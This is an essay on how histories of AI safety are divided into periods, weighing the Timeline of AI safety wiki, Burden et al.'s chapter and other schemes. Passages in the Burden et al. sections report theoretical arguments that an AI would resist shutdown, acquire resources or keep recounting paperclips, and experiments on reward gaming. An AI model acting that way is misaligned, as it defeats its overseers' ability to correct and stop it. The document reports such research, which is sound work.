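# How the history of AI safety is divided into periods, and what each division implies

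## What dividing a history into periods does

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI systems. Many people who write its history use the term more narrowly, for work against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. In that narrow sense the field is young, and its first organization dates from 2000. The most familiar version of its history has four periods. In the first, the singularitarian period, a small circle expected machine intelligence to rise rapidly beyond the human level and mostly wanted to help bring that about. The second followed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. The third was the period of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The fourth and current period began when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

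The four labels refer to an outlook, a book, a technology and a product. Because these are different kinds of things, the periods named after them can overlap, and they do. Deep learning took off in 2012, two years before the publication of the book whose period it supposedly follows. ChatGPT runs on a deep neural network, so the deep-learning period, taken literally, is still going on. In 2016 a single researcher could hold the singularitarian outlook, owe her interest in the subject to Bostrom and train deep networks.

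Historians of other subjects mix their markers too. In *Periodization*, a defence of dividing history into periods, Woolf notes that political historians use reigns, dynasties, centuries and decades as ready-made divisions, and that everyone lives in several periods at once (a pandemic and an age of global warming, for example). The familiar sequence is useful shorthand for roughly when something happened, but it can't support a claim that the field changed three times in the same respect, because its periods aren't all defined by the same kind of marker.

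### The parts of a scheme

Most attempts to divide the history draw on a common stock of events. These ten recur:

- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI).
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
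- **2012 or 2013 (accounts differ):** SIAI becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- **2016:** Researchers from several AI laboratories and universities publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- **2020:** OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a large language model.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
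- **2023:** The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

A periodization scheme divides a history into named and dated periods. It needs a criterion, which is the feature whose change ends one period and begins the next. The historian places the boundary at the date they assign to that change. A pivotal event may explain the boundary or only mark it. The founding of an organization, for example, can be a convenient date for a change it did nothing to cause. Historians using the scheme treat earlier work as prehistory, meaning preparation for a field that did not yet exist. The last period has no end date because nobody knows what will end it.

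Where a boundary falls depends on the criterion used to draw it. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, has a boundary at the end of 2012, when the field began to separate from transhumanism (the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits) and enter the mainstream. The chapter *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the history by how researchers worked, so its boundary falls shortly after *Superintelligence*, when a largely theoretical literature began to include experiments. As a result, SIAI's change of name helps mark the start of a period in the timeline, but the chapter mentions it only in passing, in the middle of an era.

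If Burden et al. had divided the history by AI technology alone, 2012 would have been the obvious boundary. They describe machine learning as undergoing a metamorphosis that year, but they treat the change as an "interlude" between two eras. Medieval historians have a similar dispute about the Renaissance. In *Pieces of History*, Savy (2014) asks whether the Renaissance was a period at all, or a cultural movement that passed through different places at different times. The same question applies to deep learning, which transformed image recognition before it had much effect on the methods of safety research.

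### Names given with hindsight

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which was formally published the next year. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A colleague who read the paper as Good wrote it could have summarized this argument accurately, but could not have described the paper as an early text of AI safety, because the field did not yet exist.

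The American philosopher Arthur Danto called statements of this sort narrative sentences. By his definition, which *Danto's Dialectic* reproduces, a narrative sentence refers to at least two events separated in time but describes only the earliest. His stock example is that the Thirty Years War began in 1618. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows of every event as it happens and writes it down. Even this chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618, because the war had not yet lasted thirty years. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), quotes the philosopher Louis Mink making a similar point, that battles are decisive and ideas seminal only in stories told afterwards. *Timeline of AI safety* likewise relies on hindsight when it describes "Concrete Problems" as a landmark paper.

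*What did Danto show?* (Northcott, 2026) separates two reasons why a contemporary may be unable to give the later description. The future may still be open, as it was in 1618, or people may lack the concept, as when astronomers took photographs that included images of black holes before anyone had the idea of a black hole. Both reasons apply to Good. In 1965 it was not yet settled that a field would form and that its members would count him as part of its history, and nobody had "AI safety" as a category to put him in.

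Northcott denies that any of this sets history apart from other inquiries. A biologist cannot tell that a population's split is the birth of a new species until many generations later. That seems right, and it somewhat weakens the objection that period names rely on hindsight, since they can hardly avoid it. The name of the latest period is the least secure, though. "Post-ChatGPT" describes the years since 2022 by how they began, and a historian in 2040 might prefer to describe them by an event that has not happened yet.

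### When hindsight distorts

The British historian Herbert Butterfield worried about a worse use of the present, which he called "Whig history" after the British political tradition attached to liberty, Parliament and a Protestant crown. Whig historians wrote history as the story of that tradition's success. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) complained that they sorted sixteenth-century people into those who furthered progress and those who obstructed it. They looked for a "root" or an "anticipation" of their own time where the resemblance was misleading. They used a mental trick to draw a line from Martin Luther to modern liberty, then mistook it for a line of causes.

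Butterfield thought that specialists mostly escape this while deep in their research, and that the fallacy enters when somebody condenses the research into a general survey. *Timeline of AI safety* contains a small example. Its entry for 2023 calls the release of ChatGPT a "likely trigger" of the race between AI companies, but the summary table at the top of the page states without qualification that the release triggered the race.

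Butterfield conceded that studying the past with reference to the present might be unobjectionable in some sense, even unavoidable. Many of his colleagues found his attack too broad, and Jardine (2003) counts Butterfield's own later writings among those that resisted such a broad use of the word "Whig".

Hindsight does no harm when it only locates people in time. Placing SIAI's early work "before *Superintelligence*" attributes no thoughts to anybody. Presentism means describing or judging people by concerns they did not have. It would be presentism to describe SIAI in 2000 as an organization set up to slow or restrain AI. Yudkowsky saw dangers in self-improving AI, but the institute's stated mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

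Before calling someone a forerunner, a historian also needs to check whether their work influenced what came later. The philosopher Noël Carroll, quoted in *Narrative Explanation*, considers the statement that Aristarchus anticipated Copernicus by many centuries in proposing that the Earth goes round the Sun. If no line of influence connects the two, Carroll finds it strained to treat them as a narrative rather than an interesting series of events. Good passes this check, since the writer Vernor Vinge drew heavily on him in the 1993 essay that popularized the idea of a technological singularity. The legal scholar Richard Posner is more like Aristarchus. He discussed the risks of advanced AI at some length in a 2004 book, apparently independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, according to a 2013 MIRI blog post. A historian may put both Good and Posner on a timeline, but on this evidence only Good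 belongs in an account of how one piece of work led to the next.

Periods are still worth keeping. The French medievalist Jacques Le Goff defended dividing history into periods, even though he held that doing so is never "a neutral or innocent act", a remark Woolf quotes at the start of his own essay. Le Goff's *Periodization and Globalization* treats periods as a human invention that historians cannot do without, because explaining events takes both continuity and discontinuity. But he held that a period must reflect something real, namely the lives people actually lived. For AI safety, this would mean that a boundary between periods should match a change in what people worked on, who paid them or whom they had to persuade.

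Le Goff saw few genuine revolutions in history. He preferred long periods with lesser phases inside them, and folded the Renaissance into a long Middle Ages. Histories of AI safety instead divide the recent past into short periods. In *Timeline of AI safety*, the first period runs from a seventeenth-century golem story to 1950, the next lasts fifty years, and the two after that last about a decade each. The literary critic Eric Hayot, whom Woolf cites, blames this kind of shortening on "chronological narcissism," in which the recent past looks eventful because it is recent. That is probably part of the reason, but a growing field also gives historians more events to divide. For example, no AI safety organization was founded or renamed before 2000.

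### The winter that membership rolls do not show

The division of AI's history into periods has already been disputed. The usual story alternates between enthusiasm and "AI winters", in which faith and funding collapsed, conventionally dated 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh rejected the first of these winters in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM.

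The pivotal event of that supposed winter is the Lighthill report of 1973. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it from the mathematician James Lighthill, according to Haigh specifically to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh. He argues that it remains unclear whether the report set off an international collapse in funding. The report coincided with a separate change in the United States, where Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use.

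Haigh then checked whether the field shrank during the winter. SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, which should have been the depth of the winter, it had 3,500. The parent society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. In Google's record of word use in English books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age.

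These data are thin, and Haigh presents them as a first step. Joining an interest group takes little commitment, and membership numbers don't measure what the members' research achieved. His explanation of the mismatch is more informative. Earlier insider histories judged the field by its government funding, which a handful of elite laboratories depended on, and researchers from those laboratories also gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Money could therefore have grown scarcer at a few famous laboratories while the discipline as a whole expanded, so their experience can't be generalized to all of AI. Haigh does accept that a real winter came later. In his next Communications of the ACM column, he describes a two-decade slump that began with the collapse of the 1980s government-funded boom in expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules.

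He also notes that the earlier winter became accepted as a period more through online summaries than through scholarly history. The same could happen with periods in the history of AI safety, which people often learn from web pages and blog posts.

### Questions for any scheme

The boundaries between periods may not all mark the same kind of change. A scheme that bases one boundary on a change in funding and the next on a change in ideas may still be useful, but its author should acknowledge the switch.

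A pivotal event may have caused a change or may only mark its date. The Lighthill report and Luther are both warnings against confusing the two. A historian who claims that an event was a cause needs some evidence that people acted differently because of it, not just after it.

A scheme of periods may place earlier writers in prehistory because later writers learned from them, or because later writers discovered their work only afterwards and noticed a similarity.

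Woolf takes from the historian Janet Abu-Lughod the observation that the outcome a historian wants to explain often determines where the history starts. The rise of the West looks like Europe's own achievement if the account begins in the sixteenth century, but more like an accident if it begins a few centuries earlier, with the Asian trading systems that European merchants joined. Similarly, someone explaining why governments opened AI safety institutes in 2023 will start in a different year, and with different people, from someone explaining where the idea of a paperclip-making superintelligence came from.

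## Periods set by organizations and public attention

Issa Rice wrote the first version of *Timeline of AI safety* in July 2017. Vipul Naik later expanded it considerably, and Sebastian Sanchez added graphs. It is now a list of a few hundred dated events on Timelines Wiki, a site that hosts many such chronologies. A table at the top groups the events into five periods:

| Period | The compilers' label | What changes when it begins |
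| --- | --- | --- |
| Until 1950 | Fictional portrayals only | |
| 1950 to 2000 | Scientific speculation + fictional portrayals | Scientists join novelists in writing about the subject |
| 2000 to 2012 | Birth of AI safety organizations, close connections with transhumanism | The field has an organization |
| 2013 to 2022 | Mainstreaming of AI safety, separation from transhumanism | The field keeps different company |
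| Late 2022 onward | Explosion of AI in the public consciousness | The audience becomes very large |

The compilers don't state a criterion for each boundary, so the right-hand column is inferred from their labels and summaries. On this reading, each boundary has a different criterion, and the compilers don't apply it consistently to other years. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced alarm about AI between October 2014 and January 2015, but public attention doesn't start a new period until 2022. Fiction stops defining periods in 2000, although the compilers still list the films *Ex Machina* (2014) and *I Am Mother* (2019).

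Rice and Naik publish some of their rules for choosing events. They try to include the launch of every AI safety organization. They also include most AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism (the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good). For the years before 2000, they aim to list important fiction and scientific speculation as comprehensively as possible. From 2000 on, they list commentary only if it was fairly notable or changed the conversation in particular communities.

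The rule for including entries therefore changes in the same year as the period. A 1977 novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death has an entry, but a similar novel from 2007 probably wouldn't. Some of the contrast between the literary decades and the organizational ones comes from how the compilers collected their material.

### What dated events can show

The best reason for dividing the history by organizations is that anyone can check the dates. Yudkowsky and the two Atkinses incorporated SIAI on 27 July 2000, and its tax filing for that year states its purpose. Nobody could date as precisely when danger from AI became a respectable worry.

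Organizations also matter because they pay salaries. Someone worried about AI in 1995 could write an essay but had no AI safety organization to apply to. The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and it announced a director the following March. By the end of 2012 it was short of money instead. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), then-director Luke Muehlhauser wrote that qualified researchers were now available "if we can afford to hire them". Open Philanthropy began a fellowship for AI researchers in 2018 with seven fellows, and two years later it chose ten from more than 380 applicants.

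A scheme based only on ideas would miss this history of how AI safety became an occupation. The record of who paid is much thinner for the early years, though. The compilers name the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the period from 2000 to 2012, but their first entry labelled "Funding" is from July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, announced grants funded by Musk. The wiki's separate timeline of MIRI fills part of the gap. It records a fundraising drive in the winter of 2005–2006, in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, but the date of his big donation is still on its list of unanswered questions.

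### The boundary at 1950

The compilers' own classification contradicts the label "fictional portrayals only". They mark five of their seven pre-1950 items as fiction, from the golem story to Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette about robots that take over the world to make people happy. They mark the other two as publications. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), Samuel Butler raised the possibility that intelligent machines would eventually replace humans as the dominant form of life. In a 1948 work on automata, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that machines above a certain level of complexity could reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities".

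Butler was a novelist, not a scientist, so he is easier to explain as an exception than von Neumann, who was the sort of author supposed to define the next period. The compilers add that in 1949 von Neumann came close to describing what is now called an intelligence explosion.

The event at the boundary, Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", is also an awkward fit. Its entry describes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human, but mentions no danger. The next entry, for 1960, is an article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the moral and technical consequences of automation. If the boundary marks when scientists began to discuss the risks, 1948 and 1960 would both fit better than 1950.

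A weaker label, "mostly fiction", would be accurate for the items on this list from before 1950. Five of those seven are fiction, compared with only four of the seventeen from Turing's paper to the founding of SIAI, so the balance did shift around the middle of the century. But several of the later works aren't warnings. The compilers describe Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as utopian, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 book as optimistic about machines that would be the "children of our minds".

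### The boundary at 2000

SIAI's founding in July 2000 provides a precise start date for a period whose actual beginning is harder to date. The MIRI timeline on the same wiki starts its first period in 1998, when Yudkowsky published "Coding a Transhuman AI". A mailing list for singularitarians opened in March 1999, and another, SL4, followed in February 2000 for discussion of transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks (risks of human extinction or permanent ruin). So a group of people were already reading and arguing with one another when SIAI was founded. Incorporation added an organization that could raise money and hire.

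The founding of SIAI in 2000 justifies the boundary if the criterion is the existence of an organization, but the founders had not necessarily made safety the purpose of their work by then. SIAI kept its original mission of building an AI until 2007, and the MIRI timeline dates Yudkowsky's realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to somewhere between 2000 and 2003. "Birth of AI safety organizations" is a fair name for the period as a whole, but its first organization came to fit that description some years after 2000. The compilers partly acknowledge this in their summary, which describes a mission that evolved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

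### The boundary at 2013

The compilers' summary of the fourth period begins with SIAI's change of name and the sale of its "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a Californian education company. Their list of events has no entry for the renaming and none dated to 2012 alone. The MIRI timeline puts the new name in 2012, but the institute announced it on 30 January 2013 (MIRI 2013). The institute had agreed to find another name as part of a deal in which Singularity University bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012.

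MIRI said it changed its name to avoid confusion between two organizations with "Singularity" in their names. The announcement does not mention transhumanism, and MIRI wrote that its mission "remains the same". Some evidence still supports the compilers' reading. During the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". In the discussion thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, one commenter was glad to be rid of a word that gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". These remarks are good evidence that people around the institute wanted it to look respectable, but they do little to show that anybody there had given up transhumanism.

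The institute did describe a change in its work. The heading for the next year in Muehlhauser's December newsletter could have been his own phrase, "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". When the new website opened in February, MIRI (2013) said the design reflected its shift away from "movement-building". In April Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research on Friendly AI. The MIRI timeline calls the years 2013 to 2015 "Change of focus", which matches these documents well.

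MIRI's renaming in 2013 is a strange event to mark the start of the mainstreaming period, because MIRI was stepping back from publicity at the time. Others brought the subject to a wider public, including Bostrom with his book, Musk with his warnings and funding, and FLI with its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, called the conference the "turning point" when top academics began to focus on AI risk. If mainstream acceptance is the criterion, 2014 or 2015 is a better date than 2013.

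"Separation from transhumanism" fits the people involved less well. The earlier closeness is well documented. SIAI sponsored TransVision, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, in 2004 and 2005, and presented at a life-extension conference in 2005. But the funders the compilers name for that period didn't leave when it ended. The compilers report that Thiel and Tallinn were probably involved in the ethics board that Google set up when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and that Thiel's last donation in the area seems to have been in 2015. Tallinn stayed involved for longer. He co-founded FLI in 2014, gave about $5 million to a grants programme in December 2017 and led the first investment round in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. That year his grantmaking reached $15–20 million, much of it for AI safety.

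Yudkowsky and Bostrom also remained prominent after 2013, but many others joined them, including Musk, Open Philanthropy and academics such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The early circle became a smaller part of a larger field, and a newcomer could spend years in the field without meeting a transhumanist. "Dilution" would describe this change better than "separation". A list of donors and directors can't show whether the field's values changed as well.

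### The boundary at the end of 2022

The compilers' label for the last period refers to an explosion of *AI* in the public consciousness, while their label for the previous one refers to the mainstreaming of AI *safety*. More people worry about a technology once they have used it, but public attention to AI and concern about its safety needn't begin at the same time. In their entry for 14 March 2023, the compilers call OpenAI's release of GPT-4, the more capable model that followed the first ChatGPT, a likely impetus for the flurry of AI safety activity in the following weeks. That activity began with FLI's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. On this account, AI gained wide public attention in late 2022, and much of the safety response came several months later, after the release of a different product.

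The evidence for the period is also uneven. *Timeline of AI safety* has carried a notice that its focused coverage runs until November 2022 and that it is likely to miss important developments after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the final period begins just as systematic collection stops. The compilers added 28 entries for 2023 but only five for 2024, a drop that is very unlikely to reflect an equal slowdown in AI safety.

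### Why the yearly highlights begin in 2013

Below the table of periods, the compilers summarize each year's main events, starting in 2013. When Rice posted the timeline on LessWrong, a reader asked why the summaries left out earlier years, which were arguably the most interesting. The reader cited the early speculations of Turing, von Neumann and Good and the founding of SIAI. The compilers answered that the overall summary and the full list did cover those years. They said they began the yearly summaries in 2013 because enough seemed to start happening each year around then, and that they might extend them further back.

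This rule makes sense for a summary, since a digest of 1974 would contain only one article. It is less useful for deciding when the field changed. There are four entries for 2008, six for 2013, twelve for 2014 and twenty for 2015, so the larger increases come after 2013 and the entries don't clearly mark that year as the turning point.

Even those counts may mean little. Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* warns that the selected events are not guaranteed to be representative, and that readers usually can't tell from them whether an organization did more in one span of years than in another. For example, the timeline's policy is to list most Open Philanthropy grants. The first listed grant is from 2015, and the timeline cites a single database of Open Philanthropy's donations 29 times. The number of events in a year therefore depends partly on how well grants were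 recorded.

A threshold of events per year also excludes quiet years that mattered. In 2008 Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives", which argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. Bostrom later defended the idea as part of his own theory. That November and December, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a long debate about AI on Hanson's blog, which MIRI later turned into a book. People were still citing the paper and the debate when the yearly highlights began.

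Slow changes are even harder to include. The compilers list the move from the term "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment" as one of the gaps. They think it is worth adding but too gradual to date as an event. They also ask when the different approaches to alignment appeared. That would be one of the first things to establish in a history of the field's thinking, but a chronology of launches, grants and publications has no obvious place for it.

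### A history of growth and acceptance

Dividing the history of AI safety into these periods makes it a success story, in which a subject for novelists attracts scientists, then gets an institute, then respectable supporters and finally a worldwide audience. It also makes SIAI's founding and renaming two of the pivotal events, although the change that the renaming marks mostly happened outside SIAI.

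The full list includes more setbacks than the table, but none of the four described here starts or ends a period. A project to build an online course in AI safety closed in 2019, and a prize for alignment research ended after four rounds because participation fell. The FTX Future Fund, which planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency company behind it. AI safety advocates saw the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a major step backward from the earlier summits.

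Some of the optimism comes from the choice of events. The rule about organizations covers their launches but not their closures. Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* gives, as a possible policy, favouring the starts of organizations over incremental changes at them. Rice and Naik list the founding of FHI in 2005 but not its closure in April 2024, though this may only be because their coverage is thinner after 2022.

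The scheme also gives little prominence to work that had no organization of its own. The clearest case is machine ethics, the study of how to build moral reasoning into machines. Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in *AI Magazine* in 1987. A symposium of the main American AI association defined the field in 2005, and Oxford University Press published Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* in 2008. The full list has entries for all three, and two of them belong to the period that the compilers describe as closely tied to transhumanism. But the summary of the periods leaves out machine ethics, even though the field already had a professional association's symposium and a university press book five years before mainstreaming supposedly began.

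## Periods set by research method and AI technology

Burden et al. describe how people worked on AI existential safety in each period, which a list of launches and grants can't show. They define AI existential safety as preventing harms from AI at least as bad as human extinction. They leave out machine ethics, though a history organized around research ought to have room for it.

### Three eras and an interlude

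The first era lasts until about 2000, and Burden et al. call most of its thinking extremely speculative. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, but he defended conjectures as a source of research ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees later likened belief in a coming singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. Burden et al. find this scepticism reasonable, because the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims. Researchers developed the framework in the second era and gathered observations in the third.

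The second era begins in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned about AI with decision theory and Bayesian methods. In decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The agent uses Bayesian methods to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. AI researchers outside safety were also starting to model their systems as agents of this kind.

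These tools let people deduce problems from a definition. Bostrom, for example, argues that a superintelligent machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down would have an incentive to turn the whole planet into counting equipment. The machine can never be completely certain of its count, each recount makes success slightly more probable, and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

Soares and colleagues reached a similar result about an off switch, without needing a working machine. A system that values being switched off too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will force its overseers to press the button. They also considered making the system indifferent to whether it is switched off, but such a system has an incentive to take large risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever a gamble goes badly.

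The second era ends with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which collected many of these arguments. Burden et al. trace the third era's experiments to the deep-learning "interlude", which they say gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like.

### Technical work in the third era

Burden et al. describe four research directions from this era, and then the building of benchmarks. Two of them, iterated amplification and debate, both address the fact that people can't reliably supervise a system that works much faster than they do or on problems they don't understand.

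In iterated amplification, researchers break a hard task into subtasks simple enough for a person to judge. They might divide "do beneficial scientific research" into steps such as choosing an area, reading the existing papers and generating ideas, then divide each step further. The researchers train an AI system on each piece and combine the results. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the levels of division, so they train a single system to imitate the combined output, a step known as distillation. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the method in small experiments in 2018, and a later team used a version of it to summarize books.

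In debate, two language models argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the judge can tell which side has the better arguments even when the question is too hard to answer directly.

Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks to find out how they work. In 2020, for example, Chris Olah and colleagues identified parts of a network that detect curves and others that detect dogs' heads. Burden and his co-authors present the fourth direction, MIRI's mathematical work on embedded agency, as an exception to the empirical trend.

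The benchmarks test systems for particular kinds of unsafe behaviour. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very simple simulated environments that each illustrate a safety problem, such as gaming the reward or causing side effects. State-of-the-art learning algorithms did very badly in them. Safety Gym and SafeLife followed in 2019. Safety Gym tests whether a system can move through a three-dimensional space without hitting hazards, and SafeLife tests for side effects in a world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. One remedy that came out of such tests is to penalize a system for the size of its impact on the world, but some useful tasks require a large impact.

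Only interpretability and the benchmarks depend on experiments throughout. Burden et al. say that amplification and debate are less well verified on existing problems than most machine-learning techniques, and that they appeal because there are reasons to expect them to work on much more capable systems. The third era therefore added experiments to a field that still relied heavily on argument. This fits the claim that empirical work increased, but not a summary that simply calls the era "empirical".

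### The case for dividing by method

The strongest argument for this scheme is that the kind of evidence available to researchers changed. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a machine might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way, and a critic could only reply with another argument. From 2017 anybody with a learning algorithm could test in a gridworld whether it gamed its reward. Readers can also check whether a paper contains an experiment much more easily than they can judge whether a field has become respectable.

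Forecasters also gained scaling laws, which describe trends they could measure. Burden et al. cite 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on these laws for language models. If developers multiply a model's size, training data and computing power by *x*, its performance improves by a factor of *x* to the power *k*, where *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. Some of these trends, which nobody could have derived from the theory of rational agents, hold across more than seven orders of magnitude.

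One objection to this criterion is that learning systems had misbehaved in instructive ways long before 2012. More than twenty years ago, an AI told to design a clock circuit instead produced an antenna that picked up clock signals from other computers. Researchers in the second era could have built gridworlds too, but many of them were imagining a "seed AI" that would improve by rewriting its own source code, and they could learn little about such a machine from a small learning program. Experiments became relevant once it seemed possible to reach very capable AI by scaling up existing neural networks, because a small network was then an early version of the systems people were worried about. The criterion is more convincing if it's based on when experiments became relevant, since there were already systems to test before 2012.

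The scheme also has a second kind of change to point to, which is that people began to question the premises. Burden et al. reduce the argument up to *Superintelligence* to three steps:

- AI progress will be discontinuous, and will lead to a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence able to dominate the world.
- Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe, because almost any goal gives it reasons to acquire resources and resist interference.
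- Building it will therefore lead to catastrophe unless people design it very carefully.

Christiano doubted the sudden jump, because a new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of itself. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities and found few. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single general agent. Others questioned whether advanced AI had to be goal-directed.

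Ben Garfinkel objected to reasoning from what most possible AI designs would do. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers have strong reasons to build planes with all of them closed. AI developers might likewise select against systems that grab resources.

Hardly any of this scrutiny involved experiments on AI systems. AI Impacts used historical cases, and Garfinkel could have made his point about aeroplanes in 2008. Deep learning did affect some of the arguments, such as the reply to Drexler that training a single system to do a whole task tends to work better than assembling one from parts. But the experiments and the scrutiny largely developed separately during the same years. Burden et al. conclude that the argument never needed sudden progress and that its other premises remain at least plausible, so the scrutiny did not overturn the second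 era's case either.

### Problems at the boundaries

The interlude overlaps the second and third eras instead of falling between them. It begins in 2012, two years before the book that closes the second era, and continues to the language models of the early 2020s, well into the third. Its starting date is also less certain than it looks. Burden et al. write in their text that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months since. But in the caption to a chart taken from Sevilla and colleagues, they put the break at 2010, followed by a doubling every 5.7 months until around 2015 and every 9.9 months after that.

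The best reply is that the interlude was meant to cover a neighbouring technology, not a period in the history of safety research, and that it comes where readers need it to follow the rest. The five years between AlexNet and the gridworlds suggest that changes in AI took time to affect work on safety. This reply seems right, but it makes *Superintelligence* less important to the scheme, because a historian could explain the growth of experiments by deep learning and its delayed effect on safety work, without mentioning the book.

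The book is also both the culmination of one era and a trigger of the next. Burden et al. make stronger claims about its effect as they go on, but present no new evidence for them. They first write that its publicity "may have contributed" to the coming growth in research and funding. A few pages later, they write that the attention it received, together with deep learning, "served as a rallying cry". The strongest wording is in the conclusion, as Butterfield would have expected of a summary. There they write that recent progress is "due in no small part" to the book and the deep-learning revolution.

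A good defence of *Superintelligence*'s double role, completing one discussion and opening another, is that Bostrom gave critics a definite target by putting the arguments in one place. When Burden and his co-authors describe the scrutiny of the third era, they start from the case made up to and including the book. This defence doesn't depend on publicity or on whether the book attracted money, which would have to be checked in the funding records.

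Some works also appear in an era that doesn't match their dates. Burden et al. discuss Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, cited in a 2006 edition, among the speculations of the first era, while the 2015 paper on the off switch belongs to their second. They could reply that they sort works by method and that methods change gradually. Their dates would then show roughly when a way of working became prominent, but would not be a reliable guide to the kind of work in a particular paper.

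The most serious worry is that Burden et al. tell a history that leads to their own kind of work. They promise to show the field "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline", and people in their positions have an interest in the field being a discipline. When the chapter appeared in August 2023, Burden was a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Clarke worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Whittlestone had moved from Cambridge research posts to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

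The references in Burden et al. only partly support the word "academic". Bostrom published the second era's theses about intelligence and goals in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press. For the third era's scrutiny of those theses, Burden et al. mostly cite personal websites, Alignment Forum posts and a podcast, so the arguments may have become more careful without becoming more academic. The technical papers they cite fit the word better, although many are cited as preprints.

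These authors benefit from their conclusion, but they can still be right, and readers can check it. They also say that nobody has a satisfactory method for making advanced AI safe and that researchers keep finding the task harder than they first imagined, so their account is not a simple success story.

### Following the technology directly

Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (2024), an illustrated introduction for general readers, divides the history of AI into just two main eras. Before 2000, AI had logic but no intuition. Programmers wrote explicit rules, which worked for chess but not for recognizing cats. After 2000, AI could learn something like intuition from data but was poor at step-by-step reasoning. Each era has its own safety problems. A system built on rules may lack common sense and pursue a goal in a way that is logically correct but unwanted. A system that learns may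 pick up people's prejudices or fail bizarrely in a new situation, and nobody can easily inspect how it reached its answer.

This explains better than most schemes why people's worries changed. Someone who has to write every rule will worry about forgetting one, while someone who trains a network will worry about what it has learned. The scheme also covers harms such as algorithmic discrimination, which Burden et al. leave out.

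The weak part of Case's division is its date, 2000. In the LessWrong discussion of her series, one reader said that if the change had to have a year, it should be 2012, the year of AlexNet. Case describes the two eras as a vast oversimplification. Her optional decade-by-decade timeline puts the rise of machine learning in the 2000s and that of deep learning in the 2010s, so 2000 suits machine learning as a whole better than deep learning. The older technology is also still in use. The same reader pointed out that Stockfish, a leading chess program, still relies on explicit search, with a neural network to evaluate positions.

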